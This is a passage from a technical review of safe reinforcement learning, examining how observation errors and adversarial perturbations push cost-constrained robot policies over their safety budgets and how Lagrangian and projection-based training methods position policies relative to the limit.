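Liu and colleagues infer from the p_s term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That advice is reasonable, but the limit falls only from 20 to 19.9 when p_s falls from 1 to 0. The effect is small because p_s covers only the next step, while the rest of the formula allows for permanent violation afterwards. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car 39 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s has p_s = 0, since no action can make it hit the wall within one step, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

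A small change to the proof makes the bound depend on the distance to the hazard. The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever state the policy perceives, so any increase in the probability of one action is matched by an equal total decrease in the probabilities of others. The change in cost is therefore at most Lε times the difference between the largest and smallest values of Q_c(s, a) across actions. Far from any hazard, this difference is close to zero, and so is the bound. Just before the last point at which braking still works, the difference is large, even though the next step is safe whatever the car does.

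### What smoothness measures

The smoothness constant depends partly on how random the policy is. Liu and colleagues use policies that draw each action from a normal distribution. A neural network sets the mean, and the standard deviation is learned separately. Suppose a reading error shifts the mean of the throttle distribution by 0.01. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is about 0.04 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 0.38 if it is 0.01. Without any randomness, the distance is 1, because the old and new throttle settings are different actions, however close they are.

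The average throttle changes by the same 0.01 in all three cases, so the car may respond similarly. But L grows as the randomness shrinks, and it becomes infinite for a deterministic policy whose action varies continuously with its reading. The car that holds its displayed speed at 19.8 m/s has such a policy, so the theorem gives no useful limit for it.

A perfectly smooth policy (L = 0) responds identically to every reading, so no observation error can affect it, but it also cannot steer around an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a three-state environment. With correct readings, the best policy takes one action in the first state and a different action in the other two. An adversary who makes the policy mistake one state for another can reduce its total reward to zero. A policy that acts at random in every state still earns some reward under the same errors, but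 it earns less than the best policy when the readings are correct.

### A limit on the harm over a whole episode

Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues allows an error at every step. It applies to any policy that satisfies the budget κ and is smooth everywhere with constant L:

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m × (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) × (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

Here p is the largest value of p_s over all states. The other symbols have the same meaning as before.

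The proof is difficult because errors change which states the policy visits. The exact formula for fragility averages over the states visited under the error, which aren't known in advance. To bound how much cost could rise when training updates a policy, Achiam and colleagues had already proved an inequality that uses the original policy's states instead. It adds a correction that grows with the difference between the two policies. Liu and colleagues apply this inequality to the same policy with correct and with faulty readings. They use Theorem 2 to bound the extra cost of the actions in any state, and smoothness to bound the difference between the policies. Finally, they replace V_c(π) with κ, since a feasible policy's cost is at most κ.

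The example values show how loose the result is. With γ = 0.995, C_m = 1, L = 1, ε = 0.05 and p = 1, the expression after κ is

0.1 × (200 + 7,960) × (1 + 199) = 163,200.

A policy that incurred the maximum cost at every step forever would have a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ) = 200, far below the excess of about 163,000 that the theorem permits.

Part of this looseness is avoidable. The smoothness assumption would justify replacing 4γLε in the formula with 2γLε, which lowers the excess to about 84,000. An earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues limits how much reward a policy can lose to observation errors, and it also depends on the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. Counting cost as negative reward in their formula gives an excess of about 3,980. More recent work still starts from that largest change, including *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies policies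 with some network connections removed.

Liu and colleagues call their bound tight because it falls to κ when the error or the smoothness constant falls to zero, but it may still be far from the true cost for errors of realistic size. Achiam and colleagues met the same problem in training. They note that the penalty on changing the policy becomes steep when γ is close to 1, which would force very small updates, so their practical method replaces it with a fixed limit on the size of each update.

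A simpler argument gives a limit below 200. As long as the policy takes the same actions as it would with correct readings, the episode unfolds identically. At each step, the chance that the error changes its action is at most Lε, or 5% in the example. If we assume the worst from the first changed action onwards, meaning maximum cost at every step, the expected discounted excess is

C_m Lε / ((1 − γ) × (1 − γ(1 − Lε))),

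which is about 183. Nothing better is possible using only L, ε, γ and C_m, because some environments reach this figure exactly. Imagine a robot on a ledge that is safe as long as it stands still, and suppose that the error makes it step forward with probability 5% at each step. If the fall is irreversible and every later step costs 1, the expected discounted cost is about 183. A guarantee with practical value therefore needs information about the environment, especially about how easily the policy can recover from a wrong action.

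Theorem 3 also does not support the idea that smaller budgets make policies more fragile, because the budget κ appears in its formula only as an added constant. The right-hand side is 163,205 with κ = 5 and 163,225 with κ = 25, so the permitted excess is 163,200 in both cases. The theorem covers every feasible policy, including one that uses none of its budget. Changing κ could alter how smooth the trained policy is or which states it visits, but experiments would have to test this.

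### When feedback corrects an error and when errors accumulate

A policy that observes the result of each action can often undo a mistake. Suppose the car with the 19.8 m/s target now closes only a fifth of the gap between its displayed speed and the target at each step. If a single reading is 0.3 m/s too low, the car speeds up by 0.06 m/s, to 19.86 m/s. Later readings are correct, so the car loses a fifth of the remaining excess at each step and stays below 20 m/s.

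Gentle control also helps when a new random error occurs at each reading, because each error has only a small effect before others offset it. When these errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the speed settles into a spread of about 0.1 around its target. The total cost falls from about 50 to about 4.5, within the budget of 5.

A constant bias still makes the same controller exceed the limit. If every reading is 0.3 m/s too low, the car adds 0.06 m/s at the first step, has added 0.108 m/s by the second, and keeps accelerating until its speedometer shows 19.8. It crosses the limit at the fifth step and stays above it, for a total cost of 196. Responding only one-fifth as strongly to each reading therefore avoids just 4 violations in 200 steps. If a tailwind pushed the car to 20.1 m/s, feedback would correct it because a working speedometer would show the extra speed. With the biased speedometer,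 feedback drives the car to 20.1 m/s and holds it there, because the reading at that speed matches the 19.8 target.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found a similar pattern in simulated robot arms, though these policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning under a cost limit. Policies trained on noisy readings of an object's position learned to discount those readings and rely partly on the position of the robot's own arm, which indicates where the object is because human demonstrators steer the arm towards it. On a nut-assembly task with 12 mm of noise, one type of policy responded only 23% as strongly to a change in the reading as a policy trained on clean data.

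That figure describes the response at individual moments from the demonstrations. Once the policy controlled the arm itself, much of the protection disappeared. In all 15 policies that passed the study's checks, a persistent offset in the reading moved the arm's final aim further than the single-moment response predicted. Malili had predicted that every policy would follow the offset completely, but only 8 of the 15 did. His explanation is that, until the gripper touches the object, a policy with a constant offset receives the same inputs as one with correct readings of an object in a different place. Nothing in those inputs indicates an error, and the arm is soon pointing towards the false position.

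The speed error from a biased speedometer stops growing at 0.3 m/s, but other errors keep adding up. If a car steers by a compass that is wrong by half a degree, it drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres per second at 20 m/s. With 1 metre of clearance, it leaves its lane after about six seconds. If the car can also see the lane markings, it can steer back as the drift becomes visible. How far a small error moves the car therefore depends on which quantities the policy can still observe correctly.

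Whether a small error grows also depends on the machine's own dynamics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains accumulating errors through stability, the control-theory term for how sensitive a system is to small disturbances in its state or inputs. A deviation that shrinks by a fifth at each step soon fades, but a 1-millimetre deviation that grows by 10% at each step reaches nearly 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

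Small errors can grow when a slightly different policy takes over, even if the machine is stable in normal operation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the machine is stable, both by itself and under an expert's control, but a policy that imitates the expert makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This happens for a broad class of smooth imitating policies, even when their errors on the expert's own data are small. A policy with faulty readings also behaves slightly differently from one that works well, so its errors could grow in the same way. However, the proof covers only imitation errors in specially constructed problems, and it does not show how often sensor errors grow this way in a trained constrained policy.

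## What happened when trained policies were given wrong observations

In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained constrained policies on correct observations, froze them, and measured how much cost they incurred when the observations were wrong. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, and two studies from 2026 compare their own observation errors with the ones it introduced.

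### The 2022 experiment

The six tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a public set of robot simulations. A car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" each learn the Run task, in which speed earns reward, and the Circle task, in which the target circle extends beyond the safe region. Liu and colleagues trained the policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized. A PID controller, a feedback rule from industrial control, adjusted the multiplier during training. The cost limit was 5 in every task. The researchers trained five policies per task, each from a different random seed, and ran each one for 50 episodes under each kind of error.

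The largest allowed error ε was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the drones and ants. Liu and colleagues chose a larger ε for the cars because the car tasks are simpler and easier to train. Each ε applies to both positions and speeds, so it doesn't correspond to a single level of sensor accuracy.

The experiments tested several kinds of observation error. Random noise shifts every number in the observation by a new random amount at each step. An action-changing error is chosen to make the policy's behaviour differ as much as possible from normal. A cost-maximising error is chosen to produce the highest future cost, and a reward-lowering error is chosen to produce the lowest future reward. A reward-maximising error is chosen to produce the highest future reward, which may lead the policy to exceed its cost limit.

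The table gives the average cost per episode for ordinary policies, meaning those that had trained only on correct readings.

| Task | Steps per episode | Correct readings | Random noise | Cost-maximising error | Reward-maximising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.16 | 16.66 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.00 | 20.53 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.30 | 2.24 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
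| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.32 | 29.56 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.55 | 14.26 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.47 | 4.86 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

With correct observations, every average cost is within the budget of 5. Random noise pushes the average cost over budget in four of the six tasks. Cost-maximising and reward-maximising errors each push it over budget in all six, and the smallest average cost under either is four times the budget.

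The costs in two of the Run tasks hardly varied under the cost-maximising error. The standard deviation was 0.67 for the car and zero, to the precision reported, for the drone. This would happen if the car passed the speed limit after about 16 steps and the drone after about 21, and both then exceeded it on every remaining step. The effect resembles that of a speedometer that always reads too low.

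### How close the reported costs are to the worst case

A true cost-maximising error raises the cost at least as much as any other error of the same size, but the one in the experiment did not always do so. The reward-maximising error raised the cost more than the cost-maximising error in four tasks, although the difference in Car-Run was negligible. In Drone-Circle, the action-changing error raised the cost to 42.04, compared with 24.14 for the cost-maximising error.

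The costs in the table are only lower bounds on the worst case. Liu and colleagues chose each wrong reading with a neural network's estimate of Q_c, the expected future cost if all later readings are correct, but in the experiment the later readings were wrong too. The estimate may also be poor in states that the policy rarely visited during training, and Liu and colleagues think the strength of the observation errors depends heavily on the quality of the estimates. In Car-Circle, when they chose readings by a blend of three parts estimated cost to one part estimated reward, the cost rose to 84.68, more than twice the figure for estimated cost alone.

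The reward-maximising error also lowered the average reward in two tasks, from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle. An error that truly maximised reward could never lower it, because the allowed readings always include the correct one.

Under Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues, an error that raises the optimal policy's reward must also make the policy exceed its budget. This cannot explain the violations in these two tasks. More likely, the robots went off course. In the Circle tasks, the reward for a given movement shrinks as the robot gets further from the target circle, so a robot that strays far outside the circle loses reward and also leaves the safe region.

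In the other four tasks the reward rose, by 24% in Ant-Circle, 11% in Car-Run, 4% in Drone-Run and 2% in Ant-Run. This fits the idea of a tempting policy, but it isn't a strict test of the proposition, because the trained policies had unused budget and so were probably not optimal.

The finding that reward-lowering errors left the cost near zero covers only four of the six tasks. In the remaining two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, other errors cut the reward and raised the cost at the same time, so a reward-lowering error might also raise the cost there.

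Jiang and colleagues give a clear case of a reward-lowering error causing harm. Their controller balances a pole on a moving cart, so a fall hurts both reward and safety. An adversary trained to lower the reward caused no failures at ε = 0.02, but at ε = 0.03 the controller failed in every run. The controller was trained on a single score and had no cost budget, but the result still shows that reward-lowering errors are harmless only in tasks where doing badly keeps the robot out of danger.

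### Later tests in simulation

For their main comparison of constrained policies, Jiang and colleagues trained new policies on two Safety Gym tasks. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a goal without entering any of three hazards, and in CarCircle, a car has to drive around a circle without hitting a wall. For each setting, they measured the share of 500 runs that had a violation.

The policies most like those of 2022 used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. When the adversary knew both the policy and the physics of the environment, the violation rates were:

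| Error size ε | PointGoal | CarCircle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.4% | 29.4% |
| 0.10 | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| 0.15 | 72.6% | 65.8% |

An adversary who knew neither had to train substitutes for both. At the largest ε, this adversary caused violations in about 20% of PointGoal runs and 22% of CarCircle runs.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how often these policies violated the constraint with correct readings, so the policies' fragility is unknown. The size of the error clearly mattered, since the violation rate in PointGoal rose by 53 percentage points between the smallest and the largest ε. But a violation rate is hard to compare with a budget on average cost. A policy with a budget of 5 could have a violation rate of 100% by committing one violation in every run, and still be 4 units under budget.

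*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports costs instead. It examines how much harm an adversary can do with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practice in a matching simulator, but no access to the policy's network. Liu and colleagues released four of the five policies it tests, one for each car and drone task. The fifth drives a car in MetaDrive, a simulator that Liu and colleagues did not use, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 10 km/h. Episodes last up to 300 steps in the first four tasks and up to 1,001 in MetaDrive.

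| Task | Range of ε | Cost with correct readings | Cost at smallest ε | Cost at largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| CarCircle | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

At ε = 0.05, the CarRun policy's cost of 1.88 is far below the 184 that Liu and colleagues measured in the same task with errors of the same size. They chose their errors using the policy's network and cost estimates, so the cost of 1.88 is better explained by the limited knowledge of the adversary that produced it than by the policy's safety.

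The first four policies are reused from 2022, so their results show that those policies are fragile to a new kind of error but are weak evidence about other policies. The same study tested independently trained policies on the four tasks, using recordings of one policy to construct errors for another in 11 pairings. These errors typically did as much harm as errors constructed from the target's own recordings, with a median ratio of 1.03. In CarRun, they brought the costs of two policies to 102.4 and 129.8 at ε = 0.10. Errors may transfer so well because the reward in a task draws separately trained policies towards the same limit.

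The drone's total cost in DroneCircle understates the harm at large ε. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, but the share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%, so the drone had fewer steps in which to incur cost. Early endings might also explain why Drone-Circle has the lowest costs under chosen errors in the 2022 experiment.

An operator who monitored only the reward could miss these failures. In MetaDrive, the average reward fell only 4%, from 256.5 with correct readings to 246.7 under the largest error, while the cost rose from almost nothing to about 12. In DroneRun, the drone's reward fell further, from 1,137 to 964, while its cost reached 256, another large violation.

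### Unused budget and closeness to the limit

With correct observations, most of the policies in the 2022 experiment stayed well below their budget. The car in Car-Run used about 3% of its budget and the drone in Drone-Run used none, yet with wrong observations these two broke the limit on the largest share of steps, 92% and 79%. The ant in Ant-Circle had used 89% of its budget, and its violations rose to only about 27% of steps. The six tasks involved different robots and error sizes, so they cannot establish that unused budget makes policies more fragile, but they do show that a policy can leave its whole budget unused and still break the limit on most steps when its observations are wrong.

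The policies' distance from the hazard is a likelier cause, but this is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how close their policies came to the limits. The rewards in Car-Run allow a rough estimate. Reward there is essentially distance covered, and under the cost-maximising error the car covered 11% more distance while exceeding the speed limit on nearly every step. Since a speed about 11% above normal was over the limit, the car's normal speed was at most about 10% below the limit. Without the error, the car almost never exceeded the limit.

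*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* includes a more direct comparison, using CarRun policies trained with a different method, FOCOPS. These policies drove more slowly and earned rewards of 721 to 794, against 853 for the ordinary car. At ε = 0.10, they incurred no cost, while the ordinary car incurred 58.5. At ε = 0.20, they incurred between 29 and 68, while the ordinary car incurred 257.

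The slower cars' lower speed is the obvious explanation for this difference, although a different training method may also have changed how strongly they respond to a wrong reading. Unused budget cannot explain it, because the ordinary car's cost with correct readings was only 0.10, so the slower cars' cost could have been at most 0.10 lower. The slower cars were still vulnerable to stronger errors, which Liu and colleagues used to raise the cost of FOCOPS policies to 27 in the same task at ε = 0.05.

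Liu and colleagues also tested whether errors do more damage in risky states, and the results were mixed. They restricted the action-changing error to roughly the riskiest tenth of states, as judged by estimated future cost. The restricted error did more harm than the unrestricted one in three of the six tasks and less in the other three. In Car-Circle, restricting the error raised the cost from 4.91 to 21.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that constant interference lowers the reward and may keep the robot away from risky regions. In Drone-Run, restricting the error lowered the cost from 48.3 to 1.76, perhaps because errors in states that the estimate treats as safe may still lead the drone into danger.

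Jiang and colleagues measured the average distance to unsafe states, but only while the policies received wrong readings. The most effective errors brought the robots closest to those states. These measurements cannot show whether the robots that normally stayed closest to unsafe states were the most fragile.

A policy can be fragile without a cost budget. The other policies tested were trained on a single score that combines the goal with safety, so they had no budget to use up. With correct readings, fewer than 2% of their runs in PointGoal and CarCircle included a violation. At ε = 0.15, an adversary with full knowledge raised this to 74.6% in PointGoal and 90.4% in CarCircle. The corresponding rates for the constrained policies that used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier were 72.6% and 65.8%.

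### Random noise and a physical robot

Noise pushed costs over budget in four of six tasks, which is a practical concern because noise requires no adversary. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* reports similar results with larger noise. At ε = 0.10, random errors raised the released policies' average costs to 11.7 in DroneCircle, 34.0 in CarRun, 39.1 in CarCircle and 128.8 in DroneRun. The DroneRun cost was about twice the 65.6 caused by errors constructed from recordings, so an adversary who knows little about a policy can do less harm than random noise.

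The ants in the 2022 experiment barely reacted to noise. Their costs rose by less than 1, while the reward-maximising error raised them by 119 in Ant-Run and 76 in Ant-Circle. A simple calculation shows how this gap can arise. Suppose a controller's action depends on the sum of n readings, each of which may be wrong by up to ε. An adversary can push all of them in the same direction and shift the sum by nε. Independent random errors partly cancel, so the sum typically shifts by only about

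ε × √(n/3),

because a uniform random error between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3. The adversary's shift is larger by a factor of √(3n), which is about 5 for 10 readings and about 20 for 130. Real policies don't weight their readings equally, but the same cancellation occurs whenever many independent errors affect one action. An adversary can also keep pushing in the same direction at every step, while random errors keep changing direction.

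A constant bias lies between these cases, since it persists over time but isn't chosen to do harm. None of the three studies tested one, although miscalibrated sensors are common.

The physical test in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The researchers trained its policy on the robot itself, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The policy received a compressed description of the camera image, made up of 128 numbers, along with the robot's speed and rate of turn. Each test segment lasted up to 300 steps, and an operator recorded whether the robot left the track.

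| Error added to the 130 numbers | ε | Segments in which the robot left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random | 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Constructed from recordings | 0.1 | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Constructed with access to the policy | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Random | 0.2 | 0 of 9 | 7.9% to 9.0% |
| Constructed with access to the policy | 0.2 | 9 of 9 | 88.4% |

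The difference between the effects of random and chosen errors is much larger here than in the car and drone simulations, as expected with 130 inputs. But the sample of random errors is small. Even if noise made the robot leave the track in 10% of segments, there would be about a 23% chance of seeing no exits in 14 segments.

The random errors were also unlike most camera faults. The researchers added a separate error to each number in the compressed image, whereas dim light or a dirty lens would change many of those numbers together. Every segment, including those without added error, had ordinary noise from the camera and speed sensor. The policy had trained with that noise and so had already adapted to it, unlike a policy trained on exact readings in simulation.

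This robot did use most of its budget. Training allowed it to exceed 0.36 m/s on 5% of steps, and without added error it did so on 4.2%. The 9.0% in the table is higher because it also includes steps on which the robot turned too sharply.

Even so, the chosen errors did most of their harm by making the robot leave the track, which training penalised by lowering the reward rather than by adding to the cost. The researchers' score, however, counts every step that the robot could not drive after leaving the track as a violation. Under the errors constructed from recordings, the median segment lasted 93 steps, so the 207 missing steps alone account for a cost of 69%. The experiment shows that chosen errors can make a real robot steer off its track, but how much more often it broke the speed limit cannot be determined from these averages.

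## How Lagrangian and projection-based training place a policy relative to the limit

Lagrangian training produced most of the fragile constrained policies in these experiments, while the slower and less fragile cars in CarRun came from a different method, FOCOPS. In exact form, however, Lagrangian and projection-based methods have the same solution, the policy that earns the most reward within the budget, and leaving budget unused has no benefit in either. Differences in their policies' safety margins come from approximations: estimated costs, update size, oscillation during training, and when training stops.

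### One update of a Lagrangian method

A Lagrangian method gives each policy a single score, its reward minus a price λ for every unit of cost above the budget:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ × (V_c(π) − κ).

The price λ is the multiplier. At each update, the program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates its cost, and changes the multiplier to

λ_new = max(0, λ + η × (V_c(π) − κ)),

where η is a small step size. It also adjusts the network in the direction g_r − λg_c, the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient. With κ = 5 and η = 0.05, a measured cost of 9 raises the multiplier by 0.2, and a measured cost of 3 lowers it by 0.1.

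Training can settle only where the multiplier stops changing. If the multiplier is positive at that point, the cost must equal the budget. At a cost of 4.9, which is below the budget, the multiplier would keep falling, and the smaller penalty would make high-cost behaviour more attractive.

The multiplier can also stay at zero while the cost is below the budget. The policy then trains on reward alone, and if the task has tempting policies, maximizing reward would push the cost over the budget. The cost can therefore remain below the budget only if the task has no tempting policies or if training gets stuck at a local optimum.

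*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the cost limit as a setpoint that the system should maintain. Process engineers place their setpoints inside the limit to allow for bad measurements, but here the setpoint is the limit itself. The paper mentions that a constraint may already include a safety margin, but in that case whoever chose the budget supplied the margin.

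### Why the cost oscillates, and what PID control changes

The multiplier accumulates past excess cost, so it reacts late. Suppose the correct multiplier is λ = 1, where the effects of the reward and the cost penalty cancel out. At each update, the multiplier first changes by 0.05 times the excess cost, and the policy's cost then changes by 2 × (1 − λ). Training starts with the cost at its budget of 5 and the multiplier too low, at 0.5.

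| Update | Multiplier | Cost | Cost with a proportional term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

By update 5 the multiplier has nearly reached its correct value, but the cost is at its peak. Because the cost is still above the budget of 5, the multiplier keeps rising, and it reaches 1.5 by the time the cost returns to the budget. That value is too high, so it drives the cost down to 1.8. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues show the same lag in a real training run on a robot task with a cost limit of 200.

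The swings in this example never die out, but in real training they may, because reward usually flattens and cost steepens as a policy becomes more extreme, which damps the swings. Following a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, Stooke and colleagues write the updates as the equation of a forced oscillator, which settles if the damping is positive. Proofs that Lagrangian training converges have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may exceed the limit before such a slow penalty takes full effect.

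Control engineers call a correction based on the sum of past errors integral control. Their standard remedy for its lag is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. Applied to the multiplier, this gives

λ = K_I × (sum of past excess costs) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (recent rise in cost),

with λ kept at zero or above. The proportional term reacts at once. The last column of the table adds one with K_P = 0.2, and the cost peaks at about 6.7 and soon settles near 5. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it may make training unstable.

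The proportional and derivative terms that PID control adds to the Lagrange multiplier update are both zero once the cost equals the limit and has stopped changing. Stooke and colleagues confirm that the conditions for a solution stay the same, so PID control reduces violations during training but leaves the final policy no further inside the limit.

### One update of CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, is the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. It allows only small changes at each update, so that data from the current policy still say something about the next one. The permitted changes form a trust region, which contains the policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. (KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are.) Within that region, CPO looks for the new policy π that

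maximises E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to V_c(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_c(s, a)] ≤ κ.

Here π_k is the current policy, and A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s) is the extra future cost of taking action a instead of following π_k. A_r is the same quantity for reward. The averages use states the current policy visits and actions the new policy chooses, so the left-hand side of the constraint only estimates the new policy's cost.

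For a network with thousands of parameters, CPO simplifies this further and treats the cost as a straight-line function of the change in parameters, Δθ:

V_c(π_k) − κ + ⟨g_c, Δθ⟩ ≤ 0.

With κ = 5, a CPO update to a policy whose cost is 4 may raise the predicted cost by at most 1. If the policy's cost is 6, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 1. If no update inside the trust region can do that, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows.

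The constraint only sets an upper limit on cost. If the limit is 5, the constraint neither pushes a policy that costs 4 towards 5 nor keeps it at 4. Where a higher cost allows more reward, training to maximize reward will therefore raise the cost to 5.

Achiam and colleagues also prove how far an update can overshoot:

V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ κ + √(2δ) × γε_c / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.995, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 563. This is well above the 200 that a cost of 1 at every step would add up to, so the guarantee is empty. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, the trust region would have to shrink to δ ≈ 0.00000003, and training would hardly move. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends this analysis, has the same weakness when γ is close to 1.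 Neither analysis allows for errors in estimating costs from sampled episodes.

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization, or PCPO, splits the update in two. It first takes a step that raises reward and ignores cost, and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. *CSPO* works out the shortest such correction for the straight-line approximation, measuring distance directly in the parameters:

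Δθ = −(V_c(π) − κ) / ‖g_c‖² × g_c.

Suppose the reward step leaves the predicted cost at 7, the budget is 5, and the cost gradient has length 4. The projection moves the parameters by (7 − 5)/4 = 0.5 against the gradient, which brings the predicted cost to exactly 5. If the reward step had left the predicted cost at 4.8, the projection would have changed nothing. The permitted policy nearest to one outside the limit is always at the limit, so the projection never lowers the predicted cost below the budget.

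Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start from an ideal policy instead of a network. Their method, FOCOPS, first solves for the best new action probabilities in each state, as if the policy could take any form. The solution reweights the current probabilities:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) × exp((A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / β).

The constant β limits how far the policy moves, and λ is again a multiplier that rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. Suppose a car is equally likely to accelerate or brake. Accelerating has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 0.3, braking has the opposite values, and β = 0.5. The probability of accelerating rises to 69% with λ = 0, stays at 50% with λ = 2/3, and falls to 40% with λ = 1.

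FOCOPS then projects this ideal policy onto the network by finding the parameters whose action probabilities come closest to π*. The purpose of this projection, unlike PCPO's, is to make the policy representable by the network. If the network matches π* imperfectly, it can exceed a limit that π* satisfies.

FOCOPS thus belongs to both families. *CSPO* discusses it among the Lagrangian methods, while *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) classifies it as projection-based.

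### The same target, missed in different ways

Lagrangian and projection-based methods are closely related, as a two-parameter policy shows. Suppose the policy is exactly at its limit, with a reward gradient of (3, 4) and a cost gradient of (4, 0). A useful update raises reward without changing cost. Subtracting 0.75 times the cost gradient from the reward gradient gives such an update, (0, 4). The 0.75 is a weight on cost, like λ. A Lagrangian method approaches the right weight gradually, by adding up past violations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* that CPO recalculates its weight at every update.

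Improvement stops when the reward gradient is a multiple of the cost gradient, because the subtraction then leaves nothing. With exact gradients and small enough steps, both Lagrangian and projection-based training stay at a policy that is at its limit and meets this condition. A network may have several such policies, but Fan and colleagues proved that the best policy overall uses its whole budget. Real training misses this target for several reasons, which affect the two families of methods differently.

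Costs vary so much between episodes that a policy's average cost is hard to estimate. On Car Goal, a navigation task, *Saute RL* (2022) reports average costs during training of 16.75 for CPO, 16.65 for a Lagrangian method and 13.72 for PID-Lagrangian. At least a tenth of CPO's episodes cost 53 or more, which implies a standard deviation of at least 12. The average of 20 such episodes would have a standard error of at least 2.7, so a policy could easily appear to be below its limit when it is not.

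The straight-line prediction of cost is less accurate for large updates. According to *CSPO*, the error can grow with the square of the change in parameters, so doubling the size of an update can quadruple the error. The true cost may be higher or lower than predicted.

A persistent error in this prediction affects CPO more than a Lagrangian method. Suppose every update raises the true cost by 2 more than predicted, and the budget is 25. When the cost reaches 27, CPO makes an update that should lower it by 2, but the true cost stays at 27. If the prediction errs by 2 in the other direction, the cost settles at 23, leaving unintended slack. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising while the cost was 27 and keep falling while it was 23. The usual reason for choosing this kind of integral control is that it removes persistent offsets, but it also causes the oscillation.

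When the cost oscillates, the margin depends on when training stops. In the example above, stopping at update 5 gives a policy that exceeds the limit by 3.2, and stopping at update 15 gives one that is 3.2 below it. Engineers can save several versions of a policy and deploy the best one whose measured cost is within the limit, but this favours versions whose batch of episodes happened to have low costs, so their true cost will tend to be higher than the measured one.

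### A projection in policy space creates no hazard distance

PCPO's projection changes the parameters of a network until one number, the predicted total cost, is low enough. The calculation doesn't include the distance to any hazard, though the word "projection" can suggest that these methods push a robot away from danger. Hazra and colleagues write at one point that projection-based methods move unsafe actions into a feasible region, but their later description, that the methods project policies, is the accurate one for PCPO.

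The car from the earlier example has a 100 km/h limit, and its speed varies randomly around its target. With a standard deviation of 1 km/h, a target of 98.0 km/h uses the whole budget of 5. If a reward step raises the target to 98.2 km/h, the cost rises to about 7, and a projection brings the target back to 98.0 km/h. With a standard deviation of 0.1 km/h, the same procedure would bring the target back to 99.8 km/h. A Lagrangian method would arrive at the same two targets.

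Other methods do work with physical states. In *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a learned model predicts where each proposed action would take the machine, and a safety filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state).

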